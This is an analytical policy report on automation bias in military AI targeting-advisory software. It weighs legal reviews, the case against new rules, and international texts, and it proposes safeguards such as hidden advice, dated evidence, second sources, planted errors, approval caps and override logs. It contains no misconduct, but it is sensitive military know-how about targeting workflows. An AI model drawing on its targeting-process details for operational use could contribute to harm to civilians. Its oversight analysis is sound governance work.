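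The legal review would extend an existing duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the states that joined it to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. The United States has not joined, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. For advisory software, a useful review would have to cover how staff use the program as well as its code, because using it may be lawful when it is one of three sources but unlawful when it is the only one.

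### The case against new rules

A commander who approves an unlawful strike is responsible for it whether a person or a program suggested the target. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents involving AI as they do when a ship runs aground. She argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security", and that armed forces can manage the risk through testing, doctrine and training.

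Her example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Human control is therefore not always safer, but the example applies less well to targeting, where the correct answer is harder to establish and outsiders have no recent accuracy rate for systems such as Maven.

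Kahn and the IAPS memo both call for testing and training, and both express doubt that a person's formal approval is enough. They differ mainly over whether the Pentagon already has adequate means to manage the problem or needs new requirements for advisory systems. Command responsibility works mostly after the harm has occurred, and only if someone investigates. The findings on Minab remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether command responsibility has worked there.

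The other main objection is delay. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force technology chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning software "begs for legislative oversight", but that restrictions must loosen as the software improves.

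Delaying an update can also lead to deaths. Suppose a program marks 100 targets a day, 10% of them wrongly, and an update would halve that rate. A 60-day review would leave 300 additional wrong marks for people to catch. If the update instead had an undetected fault that raised the rate to 15%, releasing it without review would add 300 wrong marks over the same period. Nobody can tell which kind of update it is without a test. A short test on a fixed set of known cases before each release would find large faults with much less delay than a full review, though it could miss problems that appear only in new terrain or weather.

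### International texts

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no test of whether the training works.

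Kahn notes that the "rolling text", a draft from a United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, also refers to automation bias. Because the draft is about autonomous weapons, it would help an officer who supervises such a weapon, but not one who reads a target list.

| Text | Legally binding? | Does it reach advisory systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes, through the duties of the people who act on advice |
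| Directive 3000.09 | No, but it is binding policy inside the Pentagon, which can revise it | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Yes, for the Pentagon | Yes, through its assessments of major AI systems |
| House draft of May 2026 | No | Yes, explicitly |
| Senate draft of June 2026 | No | Possibly |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | No | Yes |
| UN rolling text | No | No |

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add advisory systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these choices. The existing talks involve diplomats who already understand human control of machines, but adding advisory systems could slow the talks because this software affects far more of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons do, and armed forces already depend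 on it.

They make three modest recommendations: states should consider whether advisory systems need separate talks, apply lessons from the debate on autonomous weapons, and commission research on problems specific to advisory systems. Dorsey and Bo also urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. None of these recommendations covers how an officer should handle an individual target file.

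### An answer before the advice

The design of daily work can affect errors as much as formal rules do. In a simulated engine fire described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction and shut down the wrong engine. Only 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

One safeguard is to hide the software's marks until the analyst has labelled the image. The analyst then has to examine the evidence, and the staff gets a record of how often the advice changes the analyst's mind. Doing this for every image would cancel much of the benefit of software that searches more images than people can view. A staff that examines 400 images a day could instead hide the marks in 20 of them, chosen at random. At three minutes each, those checks would take an hour.

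People may also defend an answer because they have written it down, so the safeguard could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. The West Point study cannot show whether this happens, because every cadet gave a first answer before seeing the advice. A test would need another group that saw the advice immediately.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other ways to interrupt users' automatic agreement with a system's advice. A "reflection machine" prompts users to reconsider their decision, and a "defeater" gives them a reason to doubt the advice. For example, users might see a question about what evidence would show that a building was civilian, or a notice that its entrance had moved. Such prompts take time, and users may learn to click past them.

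### Dates and uncertainty on the screen

A target file can show the age of each piece of evidence and the software's confidence level. Research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis, and when it doesn't show users a confidence level for each case. In the Israeli experiment, giving soldiers more source data led them to treat human and machine advice alike, but may not have helped them reject bad targets.

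The date on a file has to show how old its evidence is. If it shows the last edit instead, a file whose latest satellite photograph is ten years old may look new because a clerk corrected a spelling mistake yesterday. Confidence figures also need to be checked against results. If the software labels 100 objects with 85% confidence, about 85 of the labels should be correct.

Warnings are easy to ignore when there are many of them, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stricter program would refuse to forward a file based on old intelligence until someone had recorded a new check. This would slow urgent attacks unless commanders could override it, and hurried staff might then use the override every day.

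### A second source

Requiring a second source works when the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose software marks 1,000 targets, of which 900 are real and 100 are not. A second source confirms 90% of the real ones and mistakenly confirms 20% of the others. This leaves 810 real targets and 20 false ones, so the share of errors falls from 10% to about 2.4%. However, the staff can no longer strike the other 90 real targets, and finding a second source takes time.

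Requiring two sources does not help if both depend on the same faulty information. If a militant has given his phone to his brother, the phone's location and a recording of a call on it will both mislead. A second person at the same screen is not a second source either, as Skitka's pairs of students showed. The Israeli army reportedly cut its requirement from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Dated records from before and after the change could show how much the second piece had helped, but the army has not published them.

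### Planted errors and limits on approvals

Staff can become less watchful when errors are rare. If two in every 1,000 files are wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer sees a real error about once every ten days. If supervisors add 20 false files per 1,000, an error appears about once a day, and they can measure how many the officer catches.

Measuring how often officers catch planted errors takes a fair number of cases. If they catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. That rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A planted false target could also reach a firing unit, so the system would have to remove it automatically before anyone could issue an order. Exercises avoid that danger, but people may be more alert in an exercise than in the third week of a war. Researchers have planted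 errors to measure people's performance, but this does not show that planting them regularly improves it.

A limit on how many targets an officer can approve per hour addresses haste more directly. At ten an hour, an officer has an average of six minutes for each target. Approving 1,000 targets would take 100 hours, or 13 officers each working an eight-hour shift. An army could therefore keep up a fast campaign under the limit if it had enough trained officers, but would otherwise have to strike fewer targets. Crews facing incoming missiles would need an exemption.

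An hourly limit on approvals gives officers time to review each file, but an officer can still approve one in 20 seconds and wait. The aircraft, strike and shooting experiments with soldiers and cadets did not test such a limit. A trial with known real and false targets, like the one suggested for Maven, could compare staffs working under different hourly limits.

### Override logs

A log should record when people reject the software's advice, when they accept it, what evidence they open and how long they take. If officers reject far fewer targets after midnight, for example, a commander can check whether fatigue is the cause. The Senate draft's records of target selection would cover the software's part in the decision, but investigators also need to know what the person saw and did.

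Override and approval rates are meaningful only when the correct answers are known. Some of those answers come from planted errors, and others can come from later investigations of real strikes. Rejected targets are harder to assess because nobody strikes them, so staff would also need to examine a sample of those.

Logs cost relatively little to collect, but they need protection from the enemy and from people with a reason to alter them. Logging can also change the behaviour it records. If superiors investigate only the overrides that turn out badly, officers will learn that it is safer to approve the system's recommendations.
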